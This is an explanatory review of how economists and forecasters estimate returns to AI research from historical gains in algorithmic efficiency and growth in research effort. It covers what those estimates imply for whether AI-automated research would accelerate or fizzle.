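# Self-improving agents and historical algorithmic progress as evidence on the returns to AI research

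## What returns to research are and why takeoff forecasts depend on them

Returns to research measure how much a field improves for the effort put into it. In artificial intelligence (AI), they are the percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency that goes with one percent growth in research effort over the long run. Economists have estimated similar figures for crop yields, computer hardware and medicine, because they help to determine how fast an economy can grow. For AI, the figure also helps to forecast whether progress will speed up or fade, because AI systems have begun to do AI research. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), they now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. If better AI leads to better research, and better research to better AI, progress could speed up without anyone hiring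 more people or buying more chips. It could also fade if each improvement is much harder to find than the last.

Takeoff is the period in which AI moves from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, and forecasters also use the word for the speed of that move. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a fast takeoff follows from automation alone. A machine cleverer than any person could design a better machine, he wrote, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They argue that progress could slow down even with machines doing all of the research, if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough or some other input runs short.

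### Training compute and algorithmic efficiency

A developer can make a more capable model by spending more training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into training it. The other way is to use better algorithms, better data and better training techniques. Researchers usually express the gain from better methods as a saving in compute. Suppose a new technique lets a developer reach last year's level of capability with half of last year's training compute. Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, has then doubled. (The name is a little misleading, because cleaner or better-chosen training data counts too.)

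Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer who doubles efficiency can use the same chips to train a model that would have needed twice as many under the old methods. Anson Ho lays out this reasoning in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. He warns that it oversimplifies because it assumes an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones.

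Developers can buy training compute directly, but improving algorithmic efficiency takes research effort. Research effort here means the combined input of human researchers, AI systems doing research, and the compute they use for experiments.

### The research production law

Most models of takeoff link effort to efficiency with an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technological progress in general:

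dA/dt = θ · A^(1−β) · R^λ

A stands for algorithmic efficiency and R for research effort. The left-hand side is the amount of new efficiency that researchers add per unit of time. It depends on how much efficiency they have already reached, on how much effort they are putting in, and on a constant θ that sets the overall pace. Dividing both sides by A turns the amount into a growth rate, which is easier to think about:

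growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · R^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much faster efficiency grows when more research effort is applied at the same time. It is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. With λ = 0.7, ten percent more effort makes efficiency grow about seven percent faster, and twice the effort makes it grow about 1.6 times as fast. λ is usually below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's experiments and need time to coordinate. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect, a term Ord (2026) uses in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. It is an open question whether a value of λ that fits thousands of people would also fit millions of AI researchers. In a report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the economist Phil Trammell argues that what so many researchers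 can achieve may be limited by their ability to divide up the work and combine the results.

The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder ideas get to find as a field advances, an effect economists call fishing out. Each idea can be found only once. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from web training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. With β = 0.5 and constant research effort, each doubling of efficiency cuts its growth rate to about 71 percent of what it was.

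Returns to research, r, are the ratio of the two exponents:

r = λ / β

The ratio r = λ/β matches the everyday meaning of "returns". If efficiency (A) grows at a steady rate while research effort (R) also grows, the push from growing effort must exactly offset the drag from harder ideas, so λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. The growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R therefore equals λ/β. An analyst who knows both growth rates can estimate r without knowing λ or β separately, provided that growth really was steady.

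A low r doesn't by itself mean slow progress. With r = 0.7, algorithmic efficiency grows at seven-tenths of the rate of research effort, and it keeps growing as long as companies keep adding people and chips. The value r = 1 is a threshold only when research effort itself depends on algorithmic efficiency.

### When AI does the research

Suppose AI systems do all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. The standard assumption is then that R rises in proportion to A, so doubling efficiency doubles research effort. The reasoning is clearest for the compute needed to run a model. If each AI researcher needs half as much, the same chips can run twice as many researchers.

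Algorithmic efficiency here refers to training, though, and more efficient training gives a developer a more capable model rather than more copies of the old one. To keep the equation simple, Chan and colleagues assume that this gain in capability is equivalent to a proportional increase in the number of researchers, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". It could be wrong in either direction, because a small gain in ability might be worth very little, or more than any number of extra mediocre researchers.

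With R proportional to A, the two powers of A in the growth-rate equation combine:

growth rate of A = constant · A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). If λ > β, or equivalently r > 1, this factor is above 1 and each doubling takes less time than the one before, whereas if r < 1, each takes longer. The following table shows both cases with β = 0.5 and a first doubling time of twelve months.

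| | r = 1.4 (λ = 0.7) | r = 0.7 (λ = 0.35) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in growth rate per doubling of A | × 1.15 | × 0.90 |
| Length of the second doubling | 10.4 months | 13.3 months |
| Length of the fifth doubling | 6.9 months | 18.2 months |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 30.6 months |

Another way to see the threshold is to compare the research effort that a doubling of efficiency supplies with the effort needed to keep the growth rate constant. The doubling supplies twice as much effort. With r = 1.4, keeping the growth rate constant takes only 1.64 times as much, so progress accelerates. With r = 0.7, it takes 2.69 times as much, so progress slows. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls these outcomes "foom" and "fizzle", names it borrows from the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. Foom is a case of self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI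 progress keeps speeding up even though human labour and compute do not grow.

This is why a modest disagreement about r can lead to a very large disagreement about takeoff. In a fast scenario from Chan and colleagues, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4, and the initial doubling time is 4.5 months. The pace of progress then rises tenfold in about 17 months, at which point AI would advance as far in five weeks as it now does in a year.

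Their r is almost the same as the r in the left-hand column of the table, but their acceleration is much faster. With β at 0.5, λ at 0.7 and the same starting point of 4.5 months, the tenfold speed-up would take about 31 months. The ratio λ/β determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference λ − β determines how sharply. So a forecaster with only an estimate of r can say something about the direction of takeoff but can't date it.

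When r is above 1, the equation implies that the doublings shrink so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite time, about 7.7 years in the left-hand column of the table. This shouldn't be taken literally. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits. Even if those limits are far away, Ord points out that the equation assumes instantaneous feedback, whereas in reality someone has to find an improvement, train a new model with it and put that model to work before the next round can begin. Ord shows that if this cycle has any minimum length, efficiency can still grow faster than exponentially but can't reach infinity by a fixed date. This matters in practice because training a leading model can take three months or more, which makes the table's later, shorter doublings less trustworthy than its early ones.

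### The condition when AI does only part of the research

People still do much of AI research, and experiments need compute as well as thought, so effort need not rise in step with efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that covers this case. It comes from following a one percent rise in algorithmic efficiency around the loop. The rise makes models more capable by some percentage. More capable models add some percentage to research effort, and the extra effort raises the flow of new improvements by λ percent for every percent added. Meanwhile further gains have become harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by β percent. Progress speeds up if the gain is larger than the loss, and dividing both by β gives the condition:

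r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

Both responses are elasticities, and human labour and compute stay fixed throughout.

A runner's training illustrates r. If she increases her training hours by ten percent a year and her speed rises by two percent a year, her return is 0.2. That number already accounts for her early gains coming easily and for a second session on the same day helping less than the first.

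The response of research effort to AI capability resembles a carpenter's gain from a better saw, which depends on how much of his day he spends sawing. If he saws for a tenth of the day, a saw that works ten percent faster lets him do only about one percent more work. Cunningham and colleagues use similar logic to estimate this term. A company that spends its research budget sensibly will put money where it buys the most progress, so the share it spends on running AI systems suggests how much its research would gain from more AI labour. They then adjust for how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the existing one. They consider this the hardest of the three terms to measure, and there is almost no public data on the budget share.

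A gain in algorithmic efficiency may produce a proportionally larger or smaller gain in what a model can do. Similarly, ten percent more engine power raises a car's top speed by only about three percent, because air resistance climbs steeply as the car goes faster. The concept of effective compute helps estimate how capability responds to efficiency. If doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling training compute, then the many studies of how capability rises with training compute also show how it rises with efficiency.

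Capability has no natural unit, but the choice of scale doesn't affect the condition. A scale that doubled the response of capability to efficiency would halve the response of effort to capability, leaving their product unchanged.

If research is fully automated and R rises in step with A, the two responses multiply to exactly 1, and only r matters. Otherwise, r = 1.4 leads to acceleration only if the two responses multiply to more than about 0.71. They could easily fall short of that while AI handles a small part of the work, and Cunningham and colleagues tentatively put the whole product below 1 for now, though rising. Acceleration would still be possible with r = 0.7 if the responses multiplied to more than about 1.43, which could happen if smarter models improved research by much more than extra copies would.

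Tadepalli thinks a single measure of AI progress hides the difference between smarter models and extra copies. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and Tadepalli finds that implausible. His own model separates the share of research tasks AI can do from its output per unit of compute on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough. If only output per unit of compute improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, just as a carpenter with an infinitely fast saw is limited by the work other than sawing. If only the share of tasks grows, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more work and the AI workforce doesn't grow.

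Any of these quantities can change, so an acceleration that sustains itself today may stop later. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of model-building than with others, which they say would likely produce growth spurts. For example, if the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip is 50 percent efficient, AI can at most double its speed. After that, progress depends on the parts where AI has helped less. Models might also become much better at optimising algorithms without improving nearly as much at other work. Efficiency would then accelerate with rather little effect on the wider economy.

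The condition holds compute fixed, so it leaves out another route to acceleration. More capable AI earns money, which buys chips and pays for research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add this economic loop to the technological one and find that growth becomes explosive if the two together overcome diminishing returns. Growth could therefore still become explosive over a longer period if r is somewhat below 1. But chips and data centres take time to build, so whether takeoff is sudden still depends mostly on research.

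Three kinds of evidence are relevant here. Researchers estimate r by comparing multi-year records of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort over the same years. In newer work, they let AI agents (language models with the tools and code to act on their own) improve programs, including the agents' own, in short, small-scale runs, and track how performance changes as the agents do more work. Trials and surveys of how much AI speeds up human researchers provide evidence on how research effort responds to capability.

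## Estimating returns from years of algorithmic progress and growth in research effort

To estimate r for AI, an analyst needs the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort over the same years. Both are hard to get, because nobody publishes an official index of algorithmic efficiency and AI companies disclose little about how many people do their research or what it costs. Two papers from Epoch AI, one of them written with researchers at MIT, largely started this line of work in 2024. The MIT collaboration measured how quickly language-model training had become more efficient. The other paper set out statistical methods for estimating r from such measurements.

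### Growth in algorithmic efficiency

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered test results for more than 400 language models on three standard bodies of text, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. A model's score is its loss, which measures how badly it predicts each next piece of text. The analysis needed each model's score, publication date, size and amount of training data, which were all available for about 231 of the models, dating from 2012 to 2023. For the main analysis, they kept at most three models per paper so that one prolific team wouldn't count many times over.

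Models from different years rarely have exactly the same score, so nobody can simply read off how much compute the newer one saved. Ho and colleagues fitted an equation instead. They started from the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula linking a model's loss to its size and its training data:

loss = E + a / N^p + b / D^q

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the amount of training text. The loss falls as either one grows. E is the loss that would remain however large they became, and a, b, p and q are constants. (The preferred version of the equation drops E, which the data pinned down poorly and which made little difference to the result.)

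To bring in algorithmic progress, they replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow with the calendar:

effective N = N · e^(n·t)

effective D = D · e^(d·t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. In this equation, a 2022 model is equivalent to a somewhat larger 2020 model trained on somewhat more text. Training compute is roughly 6 · N · D, so algorithmic efficiency grows at the rate n + d.

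The fit gives an efficiency doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is growth of about 2.7-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Ho and colleagues also tested around 90 versions of the equation on how well each predicted models left out of the fit. The ten best versions together gave a similar median of 7.8 months but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

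The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out everything developers do afterwards, such as fine-tuning the model on examples of good answers or giving it tools. It also can't separate better algorithms from better data, though the definition of algorithmic efficiency used here counts both. Other estimates of the rate differ, and gains may be much smaller at low levels of compute, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

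### Growth in research effort

The simplest measure of research effort is the number of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Those totals include people who do no research, and the share who are researchers may have changed.

For fields without staff records, *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) counts the different authors who had published on a subject, using OpenAlex, a database of scholarly papers. This counts someone with one minor paper the same as a leading researcher. The estimate of r also depends on how broadly the analyst defines the field, because faster measured growth in effort means a lower r. For example, the number of people working on the best chess programs could grow much faster than the number working on all game-playing programs,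 because it starts lower.

AI research also uses compute, and counting only people would credit them with whatever the extra chips contributed. Cunningham and colleagues combine the inputs by weighting the growth of each one by its share of research spending:

growth of R = (share of people × growth of people) + (share of experiments × growth of compute for experiments) + (share of AI labour × growth of compute for AI labour)

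As before, weighting staff and chips by their share of spending assumes that companies spend sensibly. Nobody outside the companies knows the exact shares, but they make little difference because staff and chips have grown at similar rates. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If staff account for a third of research spending and chips for the rest, research effort grows between 2.8-fold and 3.2-fold a year, from the low to the high end of the staff estimate.

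AI labour is harder to include. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding work by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues think this share is probably still small compared with people and experiments, so they leave it out. If they are wrong, research effort has recently grown faster than threefold a year.

An analyst could avoid the shares by subtracting inflation in the price of research inputs from growth in total research spending. But compute keeps getting cheaper while researchers don't, and no existing price index fits that mixture.

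### Dividing one growth rate by the other

Write g_A for the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and g_R for the growth rate of research effort. Taking logarithms of the growth-rate form of the research production law and differentiating with respect to time gives:

proportional change in g_A per year = λ · g_R − β · g_A

If efficiency grows steadily, the left-hand side is zero, which gives the ratio already introduced:

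r = λ / β = g_A / g_R

The same equation implies that β · g_A is larger than λ · g_R when efficiency growth is slowing down, so the ratio g_A / g_R overstates r. The ratio understates r if efficiency growth is speeding up.

Cunningham and colleagues round Ho and colleagues' result to a tripling of efficiency each year and assume that research effort also triples. The growth rates in the equation are continuous ones, which are the natural logarithms of the yearly multiples, so:

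r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.10 / 1.10 = 1

The estimate of r is exactly 1 only because of rounding. With efficiency growing 2.7-fold, r would be 0.9. Even if threefold growth in research effort is exactly right, the two ends of Ho and colleagues' interval give 0.5 and 1.7, so uncertainty in the efficiency data alone is enough to put r above or below 1.

Ho and colleagues tested whether efficiency has grown steadily by comparing doubling times before and after several cut-off years between 2016 and 2020. Efficiency grew somewhat faster after each cut-off, but the difference was large only for 2017. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though their data were too sparse to detect a mild one.

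Steady growth also makes it hard to estimate λ and β separately. If efficiency and effort both grow exponentially at steady rates, many combinations of λ and β fit equally well, provided that their ratio is right. Erdil and colleagues found an extreme case in data on the whole US economy from 1948 to 2014, where the correlation between productivity and research input was 0.974. For separating λ from β, those 67 years of data were only about as informative as three. This is a problem for takeoff forecasts, because the sharpness of any acceleration depends on the difference λ − β.

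### Estimates for chess, vision and other software

Erdil and colleagues had their best data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers estimate how much each new version gains in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Doubling computing time adds about 99 Elo points, so these gains can be converted into gains in algorithmic efficiency. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests run each day on Fishtest, where developers try out proposed changes.

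This gave them 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2024 and a daily record of effort. Using a version of the research production law that allows for random jumps, they then found that the observed history was most likely with λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48. These values put r at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The threshold of 1 is a little more than one standard error away, which is too close to rule out.

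Simple division gives a much higher estimate of 2.4, because Stockfish's efficiency grew 55 percent a year while the number of tests grew 23 percent. But with the fitted r of 0.83, that growth in tests can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent a year. Stockfish improved much faster than that, helped by a jump in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions. Dividing the two growth rates is right only if the pace of improvement can last. The ln 3 / ln 3 calculation for language models also divides growth rates, so it could contain a similar error.

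Even the better chess estimate has a weakness, because developers may run more tests when improvements look easy to find. Effort would then be partly a result of progress as well as a cause of it. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to correct for this but didn't find one.

For the other four fields, they had only an average rate of efficiency growth over several years and the count of authors. They started with a deliberately vague assumption about r, with a median of 1 and a 90 percent range from 0.03 to 37.5, and narrowed it to the values that fitted that growth rate. The table compares the results with those from simple division.

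| Field and years | Growth in efficiency | Estimate of r | Uncertainty | r by simple division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess, 2013–2024 | 55% a year | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | doubles every 9 months | 1.44 | 90% range 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | doubles every 11 months | 1.58 | 90% range 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers, 1997–2018 | doubles every 2 years | 3.54 | 90% range 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
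| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | doubles every 6.3 years | 1.08 | 90% range 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

The kind of efficiency measured differs between fields. For computer vision, it is the compute needed to train an image classifier, which matches the definition of A used here. For reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, it is the amount of practice the program needs.

SAT solvers have the highest r, even though their efficiency grew far more slowly than that of vision systems, because their number of authors grew by only about 9 percent a year, compared with almost 90 percent in vision. The SAT solvers' efficiency figure is a rough estimate that combines a finding that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware with the old rule that hardware doubles in performance every two years.

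Epoch AI gives chess more weight than the other fields because the chess data are much better, and it considers the chess result weak evidence against self-sustaining acceleration. But four of the five central estimates are above 1, and even the chess estimate is well above the 0.25 that Erdil and colleagues found for the whole US economy, so software seems to offer unusually high returns.

The table omits language models, which matter most here. In a preliminary internal analysis, Epoch AI estimated that r is at least as high for language models as for vision. People outside Epoch know of this analysis only through citations, so it is weak evidence.

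### How Eth and Davidson read the evidence

In March 2025, Eth and Davidson used these results to ask whether AI could accelerate its own progress on a fixed stock of chips. Their Forethought report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, defines r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. On a steady path, cumulative effort grows at the same rate as current effort, so this definition agrees with g_A / g_R. However, their "software" includes not only training efficiency but also what developers add after training and any new abilities that result.

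The analysis started from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for vision and compared it with the other fields. A check from outside AI used the median improvement across many families of algorithms, which was 28 percent a year on large problems. US programming jobs and computer science degrees had grown by about 7 percent a year, which would make r about 4, but the analysis cautions against relying on that figure.

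They raised the estimate for two reasons. Fine-tuning, scaffolding and methods for running models faster multiply the gains from better training, which they thought might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities might raise it by another factor of two, because measuring only compute savings leaves out much of their value. Their best guess for r in recent conditions was about 1 to 4.

They then lowered it to about 0.5 to 2 for a world in which the stock of chips stops growing. In the past, researchers could run more and larger experiments each year and look for algorithms that work only at scales nobody had tried before, where easy discoveries remained. They would lose both advantages if the hardware were fixed.

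The main dispute within Eth and Davidson's estimate is how much this matters. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments over time. Researchers can also learn a lot from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But if progress needs full-scale experiments, neither helps much, and Eth and Davidson would choose a value near the bottom of their range.

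### From 1.4 to 1.2

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) also begins with the vision estimate, then makes a series of explicit adjustments for the same considerations. The goal is to estimate r at the moment when AI takes over all AI research, which is the starting point for the paper's simulated takeoffs.

| Step | Adjustment | r afterwards |
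|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | none | 1.4 |
| More efficient training gives more capable models | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after training | × 1.45 | about 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × about 0.75 | about 3 |
| Researchers can't move on to larger hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The factor of 2 in the second row converts capability into numbers of researchers. A developer that doubles training efficiency can use the gain to train a better model, and Davidson and Houlden estimate how many doublings of the AI workforce would be equally useful. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7, and studies of how productivity varies between people suggest about 2.5. They choose 2 because they trust the experiments more.

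The factor of 1.45 for improvements after training is a judgement. These improvements can be large, and some let a model think faster, but developers may soon run out of them if the underlying model doesn't change.

The fairly small cut for experiments is also a judgement. Davidson and Houlden argue that the most informative experiments use about as much compute as training a leading model. Having more chips hasn't allowed researchers to run more of these experiments, because leading models now take more compute to train. On this view, researchers would lose less than it seems if the supply of chips stopped growing.

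The factor of 9/16 comes from comparing two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI's method, which covers systems of increasing size, gave a doubling time of 9 months. OpenAI measured the compute needed to match the fixed performance of a leading 2012 system and found a doubling time of 16 months. Davidson and Houlden treat the difference as a measure of how much researchers gained by moving to ever larger hardware.

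In the last step, they assume that software can improve tenfold about ten more times before it reaches its ultimate limits, and that r falls in a straight line to zero along the way. Each tenfold improvement then lowers r by 0.17, so the three they allow for by 2030 lower it by about 0.5. They call the distance to the limits a massive uncertainty, and the straight line is also an assumption.

Davidson and Houlden treat 1.2 as the middle of a range that extends threefold in each direction, from 0.4 to 3.6. They spread probability evenly across it on a logarithmic scale, which gives about a 60 percent chance that r is above 1. The wide range is justified because the final estimate is sensitive to the figure in the second row. Using 1.7, the figure from the machine-learning experiments, would have made the estimate almost exactly 1, and using 2.5 would have made it 1.5.

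They also tried leaving capability out and counting only how much compute a model needs to run. A fourfold gain in training efficiency reduces the compute needed to run a model of the same ability by a factor of two to four, so they lowered their figure from 1.4 to about 1. They then raised it to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques such as distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. This approach avoids the most speculative step, but it also omits the reductions for fixed hardware and worsening returns. Including them could easily bring the result below 1.

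Davidson and Houlden's r of 1.2 is not directly comparable with the r of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues calculate. The r of 1 is the return to all research inputs together, and it has to be multiplied by the response of capability to efficiency and the response of research effort to capability. The r of 1.2 covers only the return to thinking, with compute held fixed, and already includes the value of more capable models. It therefore determines on its own whether a fully automated research effort accelerates. Multiplying it by the two responses would count the benefit of better models twice.

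### Why the multi-year record carries weight

These adjustments involve guesswork, but the historical data have the advantage of covering a large improvement in efficiency, and diminishing returns become visible only after such an improvement. Ho and colleagues' fitted rate implies that efficiency improved about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, or more than fourteen doublings. That total is an extrapolation, since no two models in their data differ by that much, but even a fraction of it would be enough for diminishing returns to show.

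The record also includes a major breakthrough, the 2017 introduction of the transformer, which is the design behind today's language models. Ho and colleagues estimate that it was worth about a sevenfold increase in compute, with an interval from 3.3-fold to 46-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a fifth of all the progress they measured. A study covering only a short period would have either missed this gain or, if it covered only 2017, made research look far more productive than it usually is.

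The models in the data span more than eight orders of magnitude in training compute and include GPT-2, GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher, which were among the most advanced of their time. The organisations that built them wasted some of their research effort. When a company triples its staff and chips, some new employees are still learning the work, some teams duplicate one another's experiments and some projects fail. All of this counts as research effort, but efficiency rises only when something works. An estimate of r from this record therefore already accounts for this waste, at close to the scale on which any takeoff would begin.

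## Why the historical estimate is uncertain

An estimate of r from the multi-year record may be wrong because one or both growth rates are mismeasured, because some of the progress credited to researchers came from extra chips, or because the past pattern won't hold when AI does the research on a much larger scale. These errors don't all bias the estimate in the same direction.

### The growth rate of efficiency

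The estimate of r = 1 assumes that efficiency triples every year. Other estimates of that rate run from well below threefold to about tenfold. If research effort still triples each year, dividing the logarithm of each rate by ln 3 gives these values of r:

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pre-training, frontier models (the largest of their time) | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
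| All training, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All training, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

With r at 0.4, fully automated research would slow down quickly, and with r at 2.1 it would accelerate sharply.

The first two rates come from Cunningham and colleagues' summary of experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT. Gundlach's team wanted to know which inventions account for the 22,000-fold gain implied by Ho and colleagues' fitted rate. They trained a small modern transformer, replaced its newer parts with older ones, and measured how much more compute the altered models needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

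Together, all the tested improvements gave the transformer a 7.9-fold advantage over an LSTM, the standard design for language models before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the model for each piece of text) raises the total to about 76-fold, or roughly 1.5-fold a year from 2012 to 2023.

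Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters. To reach a fairly poor loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, but to reach a better one it needed 29 times as much. They subtracted the part of the loss that no model can avoid and found that the rest fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for transformers, where C is training compute. The saving from switching to a transformer therefore grows with the compute that the LSTM would have used:

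saving ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

The saving from switching to transformers grows about 1.9 times with each tenfold increase in compute. Rebalancing model size and training data, which developers did in 2022, also saves more at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated both effects to the compute that notable models used in 2023. At that scale, they estimated a 352-fold saving from the switch to transformers, 3.7-fold from the rebalancing, and 2.6-fold from everything else they counted. Multiplied together, these give about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. This annual rate is a little below the frontier rate in the table and gives an r of 0.7.

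Anson Ho of Epoch AI finds the argument persuasive but notes that it extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total gain would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold, and r for pre-training would be 0.5 or 0.9, still below 1. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large transformers well and hardly any time doing the same for LSTMs, so better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap.

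Scale-dependence also makes the measured rate depend on which old method an analyst uses as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts models that share one design but use more compute each year. Their efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but doesn't grow relative to an ordinary transformer, because they are always twice as efficient as one. Although nobody invents anything new in this example, an analyst who used the LSTM baseline and divided by a tripling of research effort would get an r of about 0.4.

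Better data may explain much of the rest. Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that "algorithmic" is a misleading term for what has driven recent improvement. In his experience, few new algorithms have had a large effect. The main one was reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, which he points out depends heavily on having good problems.

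Patel and Han (2026) tested part of this idea in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models using different combinations of public data sets and model recipes, with one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest compute budget, replacing the oldest data with the newest reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and replacing the oldest recipe with the newest reduced it 3.7-fold. Both changes together reduced it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, which again implies an r of about 0.4.

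That figure is probably too low for frontier models. Patel and Han suspect that small models gain more than large ones from carefully chosen data, because they have less capacity to waste. They also think better model designs mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, and a comparison of small runs can't measure that benefit.

Algorithmic efficiency as defined here includes better data, so Millidge's argument doesn't make the historical rate wrong, but matters more for whether the rate can last. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering web text gives a one-time boost, whereas AI systems could help build new reinforcement-learning problems for much longer. Data work may also be fairly easy to automate. An AI researcher can train small models on different data and see which does best, a point Patel and Han credit to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

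The tenfold rate in the last row is Anson Ho's best guess for all training, including the reinforcement learning and fine-tuning that follow pre-training. His 80 percent interval runs from 2-fold to 50-fold, which gives an r between 0.6 and 3.6. The 3.5-fold rate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, is another estimate for all training.

The data behind the historical estimate are weak. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and models soon reach the top of any benchmark, so there are few models to compare over long periods. One method is to find two models of similar capability and see how much less training compute the newer one used. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, a fivefold gain each month compounds to 5^12 a year, or more than 200 million-fold.

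Statistical models like the one Ho and colleagues fitted avoid such absurd results by pooling many systems. But they assume that every developer has equally good methods at any given time, and Ho reports that dropping this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. Distillation also distorts estimates. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute, but the 3 percent excludes the compute that went into the larger model.

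A single large advance could also inflate the recent rate. Ho and a colleague estimated that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were equivalent to about a tenfold saving in compute on some science and mathematics benchmarks. If an advance like that happens only every few years, the r of 2.1 is too high. But the evidence for progress of several-fold a year doesn't come only from these doubtful methods. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on a broad test of knowledge. From this comparison, Ho estimates progress of between 2-fold and 5-fold a year, which would put r between 0.6 and 1.5.

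### The growth rate of research effort

Errors in measuring research effort matter just as much. With efficiency tripling each year, r would be 1.6 if research effort doubled each year and 0.8 if it quadrupled.

The two growth rates in the r = 1 calculation come from different periods. Ho and colleagues' efficiency data cover 2012 to 2023, whereas the staff growth figures cover 2023 to 2025, when investment in AI was booming. If research effort grew more slowly in the earlier period, the r for that period would be higher.

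AI companies also benefit from research they don't pay for. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, and every other developer could read about it and use it. Universities, open-source programmers and chip designers contribute too. Chan and colleagues point out that leaving out such work gives the wrong r unless it grows at the same rate as the work an analyst counts. Suppose half the useful research effort happens inside the leading companies and triples each year, while the other half happens elsewhere and grows by 20 percent a year. Total research effort then grows only 1.9-fold a year, and r is 1.7 instead of 1.

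This would not necessarily make takeoff more likely. If one company automated its research, its own effort would increase sharply but outside contributions would not. The company would have to replace those contributions or make do with fewer of them, so a return estimated for the whole field could be too high for one company acting alone.

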